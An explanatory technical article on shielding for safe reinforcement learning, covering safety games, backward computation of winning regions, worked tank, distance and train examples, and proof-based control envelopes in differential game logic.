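# Shields from safety games for reinforcement learning among uncooperative agents

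## What a shield does and the ideas it rests on

A shield is software that sits between a learning agent and its environment and blocks any action that would leave the agent without a guaranteed way to stay safe. It runs during both training and use, and it evaluates actions using a model of the environment. Some shields give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while others replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. In many designs, the model of the environment is a game. The engineer treats everything outside the agent's control (other vehicles, people, the wind) as an opponent, works out how the agent can avoid disaster whatever the opponent does, and builds the shield from the result.

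In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain the method with a delivery drone that has to carry a parcel across a grid to a target cell. Buildings fill some of the cells, and a second drone flies in the same grid. The model includes no prediction of the second drone's route, only the worst-case assumption that it is trying to collide. The learning drone gets a reward at the target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step. Könighofer and colleagues trained it with and without a shield, and averaged five runs of each. The shielded drone never collided, while the unshielded drone learned to avoid collisions only after having many.

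### Why a penalty does not prevent crashes

Both drones learned by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The usual mathematical frame for it is the Markov decision process: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a function $P$ that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function $R$. For the drone, a state records where both aircraft are, and an action is a move north, east, south or west. At step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward $r_{t+1}$, a plain number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return

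$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The agent does not know $P$ or $R$ at the start. It learns about the penalty for a collision by colliding, so the penalty cannot prevent that collision. Neural-network learners usually need many collisions to learn to avoid them, because each one changes the policy only slightly.

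More training also doesn't stop an agent from taking risks that raise its expected return, which is an average in which likely small gains can outweigh an unlikely large loss. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) includes an experiment with rewards of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught by an adversary, and −0.01 per step. A detour of ten extra steps lowers the return by 0.1. A shortcut that ends in capture with probability $q$ lowers the expected return by about $2q$, because capture replaces a reward of 1 with −1. Leaving discounting aside, the shortcut is the better policy whenever $q$ is below 5%. Raising the penalty for capture to 100 lowers this threshold to about 0.1%, but not to zero.

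In the experiment, the unshielded agent never found an effective way to avoid the adversary, and its count of captures rose steadily throughout training. The shielded agent learned to get to the goal quickly and stayed out of the adversary's reach. A second test, with slippery tiles beside lava, showed that an agent can earn a reasonable reward without behaving safely. The unshielded agent did so while continuing to slide into the lava.

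Older experiments had similar results. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues gave an unshielded robot in a small grid world especially large penalties for unsafe actions, and it still took them. Their simulated car was penalized for each crash into a wall and was still crashing when the simulation ended. These are all small simulated worlds, and a better learning algorithm might crash less often in them, but it would still have to discover the danger somehow.

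### What a shield can promise: safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide requirements on a system's behaviour into two classes, one of which is safety properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A finite record of the system's behaviour is enough to reveal any violation. For example, if a drone must never hit a building and does, the record up to the collision proves the violation. A safety property can also involve timing, as in "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds".

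A liveness property says that something good eventually happens, and no finite record can refute it. For example, a drone that has not arrived after an hour may still arrive later. Adding a deadline of, say, 30 minutes turns the requirement into a safety property, because a drone that has not arrived by then has violated it.

Shields enforce safety properties, such as "never collide". A drone that stays locked in its hangar satisfies this property but delivers nothing, so the learner still has to learn the task from the reward. A shield can help with liveness indirectly, for instance by keeping the drone from draining its battery so far that it could never arrive, but it does not make the drone fly to its destination.

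### For every move, or on average

Avoiding collisions takes foresight. Suppose a drone flies at 10 metres per second straight at a wall, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and cannot swerve. It needs 10 metres to stop, so at 8 metres from the wall it can no longer avoid a crash. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the basic problem of safety-critical control in these terms, as actions that break no rule now but can lead to states from which failure is unavoidable. A shield that only checked whether the next state was a crash would let the drone fly on until it was too close to stop.

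When another agent is present, whether a state is lost depends on what that agent does next. A two-player game models this interaction. In the drone example, the drone picks a direction, the environment then picks its own move, and the two choices determine the next state. A strategy is a rule that tells a player what to do in each state. In a safety game, the drone wins if play never reaches an unsafe state, and a strategy is winning if it ensures this against every sequence of moves the environment could make. The states from which the drone has a winning strategy form the winning region.

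A Markov decision process assigns a probability to each outcome, but the game ignores these probabilities and lets the environment choose the outcome. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a drone flies north from a cell next to a building, and with some probability the wind pushes it north-east into the building. If that probability were tiny, the collision would barely affect an average, but the environment in the game could still choose the push. Flying east from the same cell can also end in the building, so the cell counts as dangerous and the drone must not enter it.

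Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, set the two kinds of promise side by side. Write $x_k$ for the state at step $k$, $F$ for the set of unsafe states, $d_k$ for whatever the opponent or the weather does at step $k$, and $D$ for the set of things it may do. The worst-case promise is

$$x_k \notin F \quad \text{for all } k \geq 0 \text{ and all } d_0, d_1, \ldots \in D,$$

while the probabilistic one is

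$$\Pr(x_k \notin F \text{ for all } k \geq 0) \geq 1 - \delta,$$

with $\delta$ the accepted risk. Under the second, a crash can happen even if every assumption in the model is correct. Small risks also add up. A drone that runs a one-in-a-thousand risk at each step has about a 63% chance of at least one accident in a thousand steps. For this reason designers of probabilistic shields often limit the promise to a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission.

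Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where an occasional bump does little harm, but much less so for cars, because a statistical assessment can easily miss rare, extreme events. A shield from a safety game must instead hold in the worst case, however unlikely, so it may forbid actions that would almost always have turned out fine. Sometimes no action is safe against everything the opponent might do, and then no shield exists until the designer relaxes a requirement.

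### What "uncooperative" covers

The second drone might belong to an attacker, its pilot might have no interest in the delivery and not look out for it, or a faulty rotor might make it wander. The game models each case as a sequence of moves, regardless of motive, and a winning strategy handles every sequence the rules allow. One worst-case model therefore covers hostile, indifferent and unpredictable agents. It also covers wind, worn motors and errors in the model of the delivery drone, provided the designer has put bounds on them.

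Those bounds make up the adversary model, the set $D$ above, which contains the moves, forces or reactions that the shield assumes others may use. The set must be limited, because if an aircraft could appear in any cell at any moment, the drone would have no safe position. "It may fly anywhere" therefore has to mean something like "it may turn in any direction, one cell per step".

### When software decides and physics runs on

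Grids and turns are a simplification. A real drone's software makes discrete choices, such as climb, hover or turn, while its position and speed change continuously under the laws of motion. Engineers call this mixture a hybrid system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, by Fulton and Platzer, gives a minimal example, a car on a straight road. Its controller sets the acceleration $a$ to either a maximum value $A$ or zero. Position $p$ and velocity $v$ then follow the differential equations $p' = v$ and $v' = a$ for some length of time before the controller chooses again.

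*A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems* (Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry, 2000) describes games for hybrid systems. In each round, a player either changes some variables instantly or picks a maximum duration and a law by which its variables will evolve. If all players pick laws, the system runs for the shortest of the durations. One of the paper's main examples is conflict between aircraft. Each aircraft carries an imaginary cylinder of protected airspace with a radius of 2.5 nautical miles and a height of 1,000 feet, and a state is unsafe if two cylinders overlap.

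### The guarantee and its conditions

Whether the model is a finite grid or a set of differential equations, the guarantee has the same conditional form. Let $W$ be the winning region. With the shield switched on,

$$\text{if } x_0 \in W \text{ and } d_k \in D \text{ for every } k, \text{ then } x_k \notin F \text{ for every } k.$$

The safety argument is short when time is discrete. From any state in $W$, the agent has at least one action that keeps the state in $W$ whatever permitted move the others make, and the shield allows only such actions. Since the state starts in $W$, it never leaves, and $W$ contains no unsafe states. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent learns or how bad its policy is, so the guarantee holds from the start of training.

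A shield that allows every action of this kind follows the most permissive strategy and interferes as little as a safe shield can. Hsu and colleagues state that a learner behind such a shield can pursue its task without accounting for safety.

The guarantee holds only if the drone starts inside $W$ and other aircraft behave as $D$ allows. When the drone starts outside $W$, the shield can only fall back on the least bad option, such as braking or landing. Alshiekh and colleagues build the condition on other aircraft's behaviour into their game. Their shields use an abstraction, a simplified model meant to include every behaviour of the real environment that matters for safety. Any play in which the environment departs from the abstraction counts as a win for the agent, because the shield guarantees nothing in that case. The shield also needs an accurate reading of the current state. If the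 drone's vision system misclassifies a crane as a cloud, the shield will correctly apply its rules to the wrong state.

Choosing the adversary model is therefore the hard engineering decision. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) explain in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* that generous bounds on the unknown shrink the region in which the agent may learn, while tight bounds may fail to contain what actually happens, in which case the theorem no longer applies to the machine. Hsu and colleagues argue that a guarantee only specifies the conditions under which a given kind of failure will not occur, much as makers of self-driving cars specify the roads and weather their systems can handle. They are replying to critics, who sometimes object that formal guarantees chase an impossible "absolute safety". Their reply seems right, but it leaves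 open whether the stated conditions resemble those in which people will use the machine.

### Where the idea came from

The theory is much older than the learning agents. Alonzo Church asked how to build a system from a logical specification so that it is correct by design, and Büchi and Landweber were among those who solved the problem. In the 1950s Rufus Isaacs developed the mathematics of pursuit and evasion, in which one moving body tries to catch another.

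Something close to a shield appears in Ramadge and Wonham (1987), *Supervisory control of a class of discrete event processes*. They modelled a plant, such as a factory cell, as a finite machine that produces events, some of which an outside supervisor can disable. The supervisor observes the events and disables some of the controllable ones to keep the plant within its specification. Disabling every controllable event would often achieve this trivially, so Ramadge and Wonham looked for the supervisor that restricts the plant least. They showed that a unique best solution exists and that a computer can find it. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall that responses to the work ranged from indifference to hostility. One reviewer said that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and the paper was not accepted until it reached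 a third journal.

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues introduced the word "shield" in *Shield Synthesis* (2015), with hardware in mind. For example, a traffic-light controller with sensors, pedestrian buttons and timing optimisation may be too complex to verify, but a small attached circuit can still ensure that two crossing roads never both have a green light. Earlier enforcement methods halted a misbehaving program or delayed its actions until they were known to be harmless. A traffic light must always show something, so the shield has to correct a bad output immediately, without knowing what comes next. Bloem and colleagues reduced the design of such a shield to solving safety games.

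Alshiekh and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, then replaced the hardware design with a learning agent and added the abstraction of its environment. Their preprint, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, appeared in August 2017 and the conference version in 2018. That same year, Fulton and Platzer independently used a theorem prover to prove that a set of control actions was safe in a hybrid model. They let the learner choose freely from that set as long as reality matched the model.

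Control engineers developed a third approach, which dates back at least to the work of Tomlin and colleagues on aircraft. They treat disturbances as the opponent in a continuous-time game and usually call the result a safety filter. Fisac and colleagues used one, together with a statistical check on the model, to let a small quadrotor learn to follow a vertical path close to the ground. The quadrotor learned a suitable controller by reinforcement learning without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a single point mass.

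Research continues in both communities. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* that learned controllers in open environments need this kind of provable protection while they run. Pranger and Könighofer attribute the slow uptake of shielding among reinforcement learning researchers largely to a lack of tools. Their new software library generates a shield from within an ordinary Python training script, but it still works through the model state by state, which limits it to small state spaces.

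## Computing a shield by solving a finite safety game

When the environment model has finitely many states, a computer can compute the winning region exactly and derive the shield from it. Alshiekh and colleagues described the usual method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The method combines a safety rule and an abstraction of the environment into a game, then searches backwards from the states that break the rule.

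The running example is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. The outflow is always between 0 and 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, so the learner must find a way to run the tank that uses little energy.

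### From a rule and a model to a game

The first step turns the rule into a specification automaton, a small machine that follows the system's run step by step and permanently enters an error state once the run breaks the rule. Engineers usually write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for sequences of events with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". Standard algorithms translate safety formulas into automata. The tank's automaton needs six states besides the error state, one for each combination of the valve's setting (open or closed) and the number of seconds that setting must still last (two, one or zero).

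The abstraction is also an automaton, with 100 ordinary states, one for each litre of water level. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second, and with the valve closed it falls by 0 to 1. The abstraction leaves out the heater, which does not affect overflow. It must include every behaviour of the real tank, and it may include others. A finite abstraction can therefore represent an environment with infinitely many states, or one whose exact dynamics nobody knows.

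The third step pairs every state of the first automaton with every state of the second, which gives 600 combinations. All states in which the run has broken the rule merge into a single error state. Another state covers all departures from the abstraction, which count as wins for the agent. The finished game has 602 states. In each round, the environment picks an observation (here the water level) and the agent picks a valve setting.

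### Working backwards from the error state

Let $S$ be the set of game states and $F$ the unsafe ones, and let $f(s,a,e)$ be the state that follows $s$ when the agent plays $a$ and the opponent plays $e$ from its permitted set $D$. If the agent moves first in each round, the losing states build up as follows:

$$L_0 = F, \qquad L_{i+1} = L_i \cup \{\, s \in S : \forall a \; \exists e \in D \;\; f(s,a,e) \in L_i \,\}.$$

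A state joins the losing set if, for every action the agent has, the opponent has a reply that leads to a state already in the set. Since $S$ is finite, the set stops growing at some point. Call the result $L$. The winning region is $W = S \setminus L$, and the shield allows in each state $s$ of $W$ the actions

$$\text{Safe}(s) = \{\, a : f(s,a,e) \in W \text{ for every } e \in D \,\}.$$

A pre-shield gives the agent this list, while a post-shield, like the one Alshiekh and colleagues use, replaces an unsafe choice with a fixed action from the list.

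The losing positions can be computed in time linear in the size of the game. The program splits each round into two half-steps, so that every position belongs to one player. An opponent's position is losing for the agent if any move from it leads to a losing position, while an agent's position is losing only if all its moves do. At each of the agent's positions, the program keeps a count of the moves not yet known to lose and lowers it when one is found to lose, so it handles each move only once. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, give the running time as $O(|V|+|E|)$, where $|V|$ is the number of positions and $|E|$ the number of moves. They also point out that the number of the pass in which a position joins the losing set equals the number of moves within which the opponent can force a violation.

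### A game small enough to solve by hand

Suppose an agent is at distance $d$ from a hazard, where $d$ is a whole number capped at 10, and the agent crashes if $d$ reaches 0 or less. In each round, the agent picks $a \in \{-1, 0, +1\}$, the opponent then picks $e \in \{0, 1\}$, and $d$ becomes $d + a - e$.

The search starts with $L_0 = \{0\}$. The only state that could join in the first pass is $d = 1$, because from further away the agent can avoid reaching 0 by playing 0 or +1. But at $d = 1$ it can also play +1, which leaves it at distance 1 or 2. Nothing joins, the search ends after a single pass, and $W = \{d \geq 1\}$. The allowed actions follow from the worst reply, $e = 1$:

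| Distance | After −1 | After 0 | After +1 | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crash | crash | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | crash | 1 | 2 | 0, +1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1, 0, +1 |

Every action is safe at distance 3 or more, so the shield intervenes only within two steps of the hazard.

If the opponent can also play $e = 2$, the agent's best move at $d = 1$ is still +1, but the reply 2 takes it to 0, so 1 joins the losing set. At $d = 2$ the same moves lead to 1, so 2 joins on the next pass. Each pass adds one more distance, and after ten passes even $d = 10$ has joined. This one extra move leaves $W$ empty, whereas before the agent was safe at every distance. Raising the cap would only delay the crash, because the opponent can close the distance by at least one step per round.

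Momentum has a milder effect. Suppose $e$ is at most 1 again, but the agent's move can change by only 1 per round, so it cannot go from −1 straight to +1. Each game state must now include the previous move. Distance 1 is losing if that move was −1, because the agent can do no better than 0 next and the opponent can close the gap. Playing −1 at distance 3 could lead to this losing state, so the shield now allows −1 only at distance 4 or more. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) study such rules in general, including limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). They prove that a shield for a rule on the $k$-th rate of change needs to remember exactly $k$ past states. Including these states multiplies the size of the game, so they solve it in stages. They start with the speed limit, then skip every history that breaks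 it when they solve for the acceleration limit.

### Where the tank's limits come from

For the tank, the search produces two thresholds that the designer did not specify. The shield does not let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in while none flows out. The level can therefore reach at most 99 litres if the valve opens at 93, but it could reach 100 if the valve opens at 94, which the rule counts as an overflow.

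At low levels, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can drain. Starting from 4 litres, at least 1 litre remains when the agent can reopen the valve, after which the inflow at least matches the outflow. Starting from 3 litres, the tank could run dry. The outflow could be zero for all three seconds, but the abstraction does not exclude the worst case, so the shield blocks closing the valve.

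### Who moves first

In the distance game, as in the drone model of Könighofer and colleagues, the agent moves before the opponent. In the tank game, the agent sees the environment's choice before it acts. A state there is losing if the environment has some choice for which every agent action is bad, so the quantifiers in the formula change from $\forall a\, \exists e$ to $\exists e\, \forall a$.

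Moving second can only help the agent. If the agent at distance 1 could see that the opponent was about to play 0, it could safely stay where it was, but when it moves first it has to play +1. The order doesn't change the winning region in this game, but it can in others. For example, a robot that has to step left or right while a crate falls on one of the two sides is always safe if it sees where the crate is falling before it steps, but has no safe action if it must step first.

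Real agents often act at the same moment. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) proves that in such games, allowing exactly the actions that stay in the winning region is still a winning strategy, and the most permissive one. For the robot, choosing simultaneously is as bad as going first, because stepping at random might save it half the time but doesn't guarantee safety. A designer who is unsure of the order should let the agent move first in the model, since an action that is safe against every reply is still safe if the agent can see the others' moves before choosing.

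Slow sensors weaken the agent's position further. If its latest observation is one round old, it must choose an action that is safe in every state the world could now be in. Suppose it last saw distance 2 and then played +1. The distance is now 3 or 2, so it cannot play −1, which is safe at 3 but not at 2. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) describes how to solve such games by adding the agent's most recent actions to each state. With three actions, each round of delay roughly triples the number of states.

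### Why the shield is safe and blocks no more than it must

The safety guarantee depends on every state in $W$ having at least one safe action. The backward search ensures this by moving any state without one to the losing set.

The proof of minimal interference considers any action that the shield blocks. Such an action can lead out of $W$, and from there the environment can force a violation of the rule within a finite number of steps, whatever the agent does. Alshiekh and colleagues then construct an environment that chooses at random among everything the abstraction permits, so every finite sequence of permitted events has a positive probability, including those that end in a violation. An agent that took the blocked action would therefore risk a violation, and nothing it did later could reduce that risk to zero. Because everything observed so far is consistent with this environment,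 any shield that guarantees safety in every environment covered by the abstraction must also block the action.

"Minimal" is relative to the abstraction. If the designer knew that the outflow never exceeded half a litre per second, they could use a more precise abstraction that would let the agent close the valve at a lower level. A coarser abstraction is easier to build and makes the game quicker to solve, but the resulting shield blocks more harmless actions.

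### Why safety has a most permissive strategy and liveness has none

In a safety game, no winning strategy can take an action that might lead outside $W$, because from there the opponent can force a violation. The rule "take any action that stays in $W$" therefore allows everything that any winning strategy would do. The rule is itself winning, so it is the most permissive winning strategy, and it needs no memory beyond the current game state. *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) proves this and also a converse. If any game on a finite graph has a most permissive winning strategy, then its states can be relabelled as safe or unsafe so that the same strategy is the most permissive one in the resulting safety game.

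A liveness objective, such as requiring a drone to eventually leave its depot, may have no most permissive strategy. The drone may wait for any finite time before leaving. But a strategy that allowed every finite delay would have to allow another minute of waiting at every point, so it would also allow the drone to wait forever. Any strategy that rules this out must limit the delay, and raising the limit always gives a more permissive strategy.

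Bernet and colleagues settle for a strategy that allows every behavior the memoryless winning strategies allow. They add counters that limit how often undesirable states may recur before something good happens, and they treat a counter overflow as an unsafe state. The result is again a safety game, though it may be exponentially larger than the original game.

*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) offers another partial remedy, strategy templates, which describe a family of strategies by local conditions on moves. Some moves are forbidden, and others are allowed only finitely often. A third kind of condition applies to groups of moves. For example, if the drone returns to the depot infinitely often, it must take the eastern or the western route to the customer infinitely often. If the eastern route closes, the drone can still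 satisfy the condition by taking the western one, without the game being solved again. The method can fail to find a solution that exists, but a prototype found the full winning region in all 1,400 benchmark games.

A condition on infinite runs doesn't require the drone to leave at any particular moment, so a shield that uses templates must add a mechanism to make the drone leave. In *Follow the STARs* (2025), which applies templates to learned policies, the shield lowers the probability of a "finitely often" move each time the agent makes it, until that probability reaches zero. Unsafe moves have probability zero from the start.

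### When no state is safe

In a finite safety game, one of the two players has a winning strategy from each state. If the starting state is outside the winning region $W$, as it must be when $W$ is empty, the agent has no strategy that guarantees safety against the modelled opponent, however long it trains. The designer then has to change the model or the requirement.

One option is to restrict the opponent. Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that taking moves away from the opponent never shrinks $W$ and can enlarge it. In the distance game, suppose the opponent may play $e = 2$ at most $m$ times in total and otherwise plays 0 or 1. Each use can reduce the distance by one step that the agent cannot regain against good play. The agent therefore needs a reserve of $m$ steps, and $W$ becomes the set of states with $d \geq 1 + m$, where $m$ is the number of uses left. Against an opponent with two such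 moves, the agent can stay safe if it starts at distance 3 or more. This guarantee holds only if the real opponent obeys the restriction. Giving the agent an action +2 would also solve the problem, without restricting the opponent.

The designer can also require safety for only a limited number of rounds. In the unrestricted game, no opponent can cause a crash from distance 10 in fewer than ten rounds, so a shield can guarantee nine safe rounds, which may be enough for a short mission.

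Hsain and Almuhammadi tried both kinds of change on a computer network with five machines. The defender must keep the database and its backup from being compromised or destroyed at the same time, and must keep at least three machines in service. The attacker may use its "destroy" action at most twice. The winning region $W$ has 23,730 states. Removing the limit on destruction shrinks it to 20,526, while requiring only two machines in service raises it to 33,966. But the size of $W$ is a poor guide to how well the defence works. With the original rules, they trained attackers and defenders against each other on two other network layouts, whose winning regions differed by only 548 states. The defender kept about 23% of the machines clean in one and 81% in the other.

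If no such change is acceptable, the remaining option is to give up the worst-case guarantee and accept a small probability of failure. Tempest, the shield-building program behind the library of Pranger and Könighofer, supports this. It calculates the risk of each action, meaning the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then plays as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is below a chosen threshold, and if there are none, it allows the least risky one. This fallback would not help in the distance game with $e = 2$, where a determined opponent makes the risk of every action 1, so they all tie. The backward search can break the tie, because it shows which action delays the crash longest.

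### Tools and scale in 2025 and 2026

The original examples were tiny. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second, and the shield that took longest, for a Pac-Man-like maze, in under seven seconds. Könighofer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best methods could handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more states.

Despite the linear running time, large games can be hard to solve because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components in the model. The game for the five-machine network has 150,000 states, since it tracks which of five statuses each machine has, whose turn it is, and the states of two automata. Solving it took only four passes, but each additional machine multiplies the number of states by five, so ten machines would give about 470 million. Leaving out whatever does not affect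 safety is usually the most effective way to keep a game manageable.

Solving a finite safety game for a continuous system requires dividing its state space into a grid of cells. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this and solves the game on the cells. Computing exactly which cells the system can reach from a given cell is hard, so the tool estimates this by simulation. This makes the tool fully automatic, but a simulation can miss a rare transition, which weakens the guarantee. Finer grids give more precise shields that take up more memory, and the tool compresses the finished shield into a decision tree.

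Pranger and Könighofer released the Python library TempestPy in June 2026. It works with Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments. For a set of grid worlds called MiniGridSafe, it generates the game model automatically, so users don't have to build an abstraction by hand, and then calculates all the risks once, before training. The release also added sound algorithms for games that include both chance and an adversary, so that numerical error cannot cause a risky action to be classified as safe.

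Their adversarial grid experiment used a risk threshold of zero, which makes the shield equivalent to one from a plain safety game. Only the shielded learner avoided the adversary, but the comparison favours the shield, which had a correct model of the grid that the unshielded learner lacked. The adversary followed a fixed patrol route, although the shield's model let it move freely. The experiment therefore shows that a worst-case shield can leave the agent enough freedom to learn the task, but it did not test the shield against an adversary that pursues the agent.

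## Shields taken from proofs about hybrid systems

The methods for finite games list the winning region state by state, which is impossible for a train because its position and speed can take any real value. Dividing the track and the range of speeds into cells makes the list finite, but the result holds only for one set of brakes and one length of track. The alternative is to describe the winning region with a formula, such as an inequality relating the train's speed to the distance it has left. A finite proof that the agent can keep the formula true then covers infinitely many states.

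### The logic

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, introduces a logic for such proofs, called differential dynamic logic. Its models are hybrid programs, short programs that can contain differential equations:

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| $x := \theta$ | set $x$ to the value of $\theta$ |
| $?Q$ | continue only if $Q$ is true, otherwise discard the run |
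| $\alpha ; \beta$ | run $\alpha$, then $\beta$ |
| $\alpha \cup \beta$ | run either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ |
| $\alpha^*$ | repeat $\alpha$ any number of times |
| $x' = f(x) \,\&\, Q$ | let $x$ evolve for any length of time while $Q$ stays true |

Because of the open choices, one program stands for many possible runs. The box formula $[\alpha]P$ means that $P$ is true after every run of $\alpha$. A typical safety claim is

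$$\text{init} \rightarrow [(\text{ctrl}; \text{plant})^*]\,\text{safe}.$$

If the system starts in a state that satisfies "init", then "safe" holds no matter how many times the controller (ctrl) acts and the physics (plant) runs. The physics may stop at any moment, so the claim also covers the time between decisions.

The proof needs a loop invariant, a formula Inv with three properties:

$$\text{init} \rightarrow \text{Inv}, \qquad \text{Inv} \rightarrow [\text{ctrl}; \text{plant}]\,\text{Inv}, \qquad \text{Inv} \rightarrow \text{safe}.$$

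The safety argument is then the same as for the winning region $W$. In a finite game a backward search always finds $W$, but here somebody has to come up with the invariant. The theorem prover KeYmaera X then checks the proof. Its soundness depends on under 2,000 lines of its own code, and usually also on outside solvers for the arithmetic.

### A train that has to stop in time

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a simple model of a train. The train is at position $x$, moves at speed $v$, and must not pass a point $e$, the end of the stretch of track that the network has cleared for it. It can brake at rate $B$ or accelerate at rate $A$, and it makes a new decision at least every $T$ seconds, the decision period:

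$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ctrl} &\equiv (a := -B) \,\cup\, (?G;\; a := A)\\
\text{plant} &\equiv t := 0;\; \{x' = v,\; v' = a,\; t' = 1 \;\&\; t \le T \wedge v \ge 0\}\\
\text{safe} &\equiv x \le e
\end{aligned}$$

The train may always brake, but it may accelerate only if the guard $G$ is true. The task is to find $G$.

Braking from speed $v$ takes $v/B$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, so the train needs $v^2/2B$ metres to stop. It can still stop in time as long as

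$$x + \frac{v^2}{2B} \le e.$$

Braking preserves this invariant. Each metre the train travels while braking shortens its stopping distance by a metre, so the left side changes at the rate $v + v(-B)/B = 0$.

If the train accelerates for a full period, it travels $vT + AT^2/2$ metres and reaches speed $v + AT$. It must then still be able to stop, so the guard is

$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e.$$

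Checking the end of the period is enough, because the left side of the invariant only grows while the train accelerates. The guard is also no stricter than necessary, because if it fails, the environment can let the whole period pass, after which even full braking takes the train past $e$.

A train travelling at 20 metres per second with $B = 1$, $A = 0.5$ and $T = 1$ needs 200 metres to stop. It may accelerate only if it has at least 230.4 metres left, a threshold that rises with $T$. Between these distances it has to brake, since the model has no third action. Feng and colleagues also describe a train that can choose any acceleration between $-B$ and $A$. At the same values, that train could coast until it had 220 metres left. How much the shield permits therefore depends on which actions the designer wrote into the model.

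The box formula covers every run, so every choice that "ctrl" leaves open is safe. The proved controller therefore defines a set of permitted actions, which engineers call a control envelope, and it can serve as a shield. A learning agent can choose between braking and accelerating to improve speed, energy use or comfort, and the shield overrides it only if it tries to accelerate when the guard is false.

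### Adding an opponent

In the box formula, all choices count against safety, including the agent's own. The designer therefore has to supply the guard before the proof can succeed. Differential game logic adds choices that the agent resolves in its own favour. If $\cap$ marks such a choice, the formula

$$[((a := -B \,\cap\, a := A);\; \text{plant})^*]\; x \le e$$

is true in exactly those states from which the agent has a winning strategy. It needs no guard, because the agent picks the better action while the opponent decides how long each period lasts, up to $T$. The literature calls the two players Angel and Demon, but papers differ on which of them is the controller. As *Differential Game Logic* (2014) shows, they cannot both have a winning strategy from the same state when one wins exactly if the other loses.

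Other agents enter the model as further choices for the opponent. Suppose a second train runs ahead at position $y$ and speed $w$, and in each round the opponent sets its acceleration to anything down to $-B$. The train behind can stay safe if $x \le y$ and

$$x + \frac{v^2}{2B} \le y + \frac{w^2}{2B}.$$

The last term is the distance the leading train needs to stop, assuming it cannot brake harder than $B$. If it hits a fallen tree, it may stop much faster, and the guarantee no longer applies. A more cautious designer would drop the term and assume the leading train can stop instantly. In these games, the players act between stretches of motion and decide how long each stretch lasts. *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015) extends the logic to players who can also steer during the motion.

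*Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) treats each proof that the agent can win as a program that plays a winning strategy, and different proofs can give different strategies. But a single strategy may make a poor shield, because a useful shield has to permit as many safe actions as possible. For example, always braking wins the train game from every state in the winning region, but a shield that allowed only braking would stop the train and keep it stopped.

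Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, represent such sets of actions with subvalue maps. A subvalue map attaches a formula to each point in the game, describing states from which the agent can win the rest of the game. The agent may take any action that leads to a state satisfying the next formula. The agent could reach a winnable state where the map allows none of the winning moves, so Kabra and colleagues require that the map always leave at least one action open. They prove that a most permissive map exists for every game in the logic.

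### How CESAR fills in the blanks

For safety, an earlier algorithm finds the guards automatically. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, start from a sketch of the model that contains the actions, the differential equations and the safety condition, but leaves the invariant and the guards blank. Game logic gives the best possible answer at once:

$$I = [((\text{act}_1 \cap \dots \cap \text{act}_n);\; \text{plant})^*]\,\text{safe}, \qquad G_i = [\text{act}_i;\; \text{plant}]\, I.$$

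Here $I$ is the winning region, and $G_i$ allows action $i$ whenever running it for one period is sure to end inside $I$. A shield cannot use these formulas directly, because it would have to solve a game at every decision. CESAR replaces the game with simpler ones that are at least as hard for the agent, so any state from which the agent wins a simpler game is also safe in the original.

The first simplification makes the agent pick one action and repeat it forever. For the train, repeated braking is the same as continuous braking, so the loop can be removed and ordinary algebra gives the stopping-distance formula. CESAR then computes the guard by running the acceleration for one period.

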